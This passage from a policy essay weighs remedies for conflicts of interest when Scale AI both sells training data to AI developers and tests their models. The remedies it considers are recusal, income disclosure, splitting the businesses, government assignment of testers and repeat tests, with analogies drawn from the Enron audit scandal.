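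Another view is that strict rules would leave too few able testers. Much of the expertise is in companies that developers pay, and it is scarce because the work changes so fast. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. People who build training data and tests for new models every week are likely to be more up to date than people who see a model twice a year. The EU code seems to reflect part of this argument, since it excuses developers that look for an independent evaluator and cannot find one.

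How serious the shortage would be depends on what the rule excludes. In a hypothetical market, ten firms can run a good chemistry test, and five large developers each buy other services from four of them. Eight of the ten firms have at least one of these developers as a customer. A rule against all firms that sell to developers would leave two testers for the whole industry, while a rule that only stops firms from testing their own customers would leave each developer with six.

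Accounting offers some support for the second kind of rule. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American history. In 2002, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, though the firms can still sell those services to other clients. The large accounting firms survived the change. But there are so few of them that a multinational with consulting contracts at several can struggle to find an auditor, and AI testing is a much smaller field.

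Exceptions for conflicted firms tend to prolong the shortage of independent testers, which is probably the best answer to the worry about capacity. If developers can always hire a supplier they already know, independent testers will struggle to win enough work to grow. Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and California's register becomes compulsory in 2029, so new firms have some time to appear.

### Remedies short of exclusion

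Scale could gain the most independence for the least effort by recusing itself from testing models made by any company that owns part of it or buys its data. It would then have no contract to protect or owner to please when it wrote a report. In February 2025, such a rule would have barred Scale from testing models from most of the large American developers, though not the small companies. Today the rule would matter most for Meta.

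Recusal does not reassure Meta's rivals, who may fear unfair scores or leaks. It also does not cover companies that are not customers yet. Scale's new chief executive wants more work from leading laboratories, and a firm can go easy on a developer it hopes to sell to later. Banning Scale from selling data to a developer for a year after testing its model would address this, but Scale would lose some revenue from its main business.

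A cheaper safeguard would be for Scale to tell the government, with each report, what share of its income came from the developer it had tested and what share came from that developer's competitors. Giving these shares in broad bands, such as "5% to 10%", would protect most commercial secrets. Officials could ask for a second test whenever either share was high.

Disclosure leaves every incentive in place, and it can even increase bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Professional testers may behave better than participants in an experiment. But disclosure is more useful if a high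 figure automatically triggers a check than if an official only has to bear it in mind.

Separating the data and testing businesses within Scale would address other problems. People who write tests but not training data could less easily carry their habits, their questions or their knowledge of the next test into that data. They would also be less tempted to find faults that Scale could sell data to fix, provided their bonuses do not depend on data sales. But a chief executive responsible for the profits of both businesses could still worry about an important customer. Only making the testing business a separate company with its own owners would prevent that. The testers would then lose easy access to the experts who make their work good, and the new company would have to support itself on test fees.

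If the government assigned testers, a developer could not shop around for a lenient one or drop Scale as its tester after a harsh report. Assigning auditors was part of the set of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Assignment protects independence less when the tester also sells other services, because a developer could still cancel its data contract with Scale. It therefore works best combined with recusal, so that Scale is never assigned to test a Meta model. The government would also need more than one tester to choose from.

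Of these remedies, only repeat tests by a second body could catch a biased result. They would reveal altered scores and slanted grading whatever the motive, including hostility to a rival. They would also take up scarce time. If Scale tested fifty models a year and the center repeated a fifth of the tests, the center would have ten extra evaluations to do. At its earlier pace of 24 a year, that would take about five months, though running a finished set of questions should be faster. Repeat tests would not protect a rival's secrets. The second body would also have to write some of its own questions, because rerunning Scale's would reproduce any bias in how Scale chose them.
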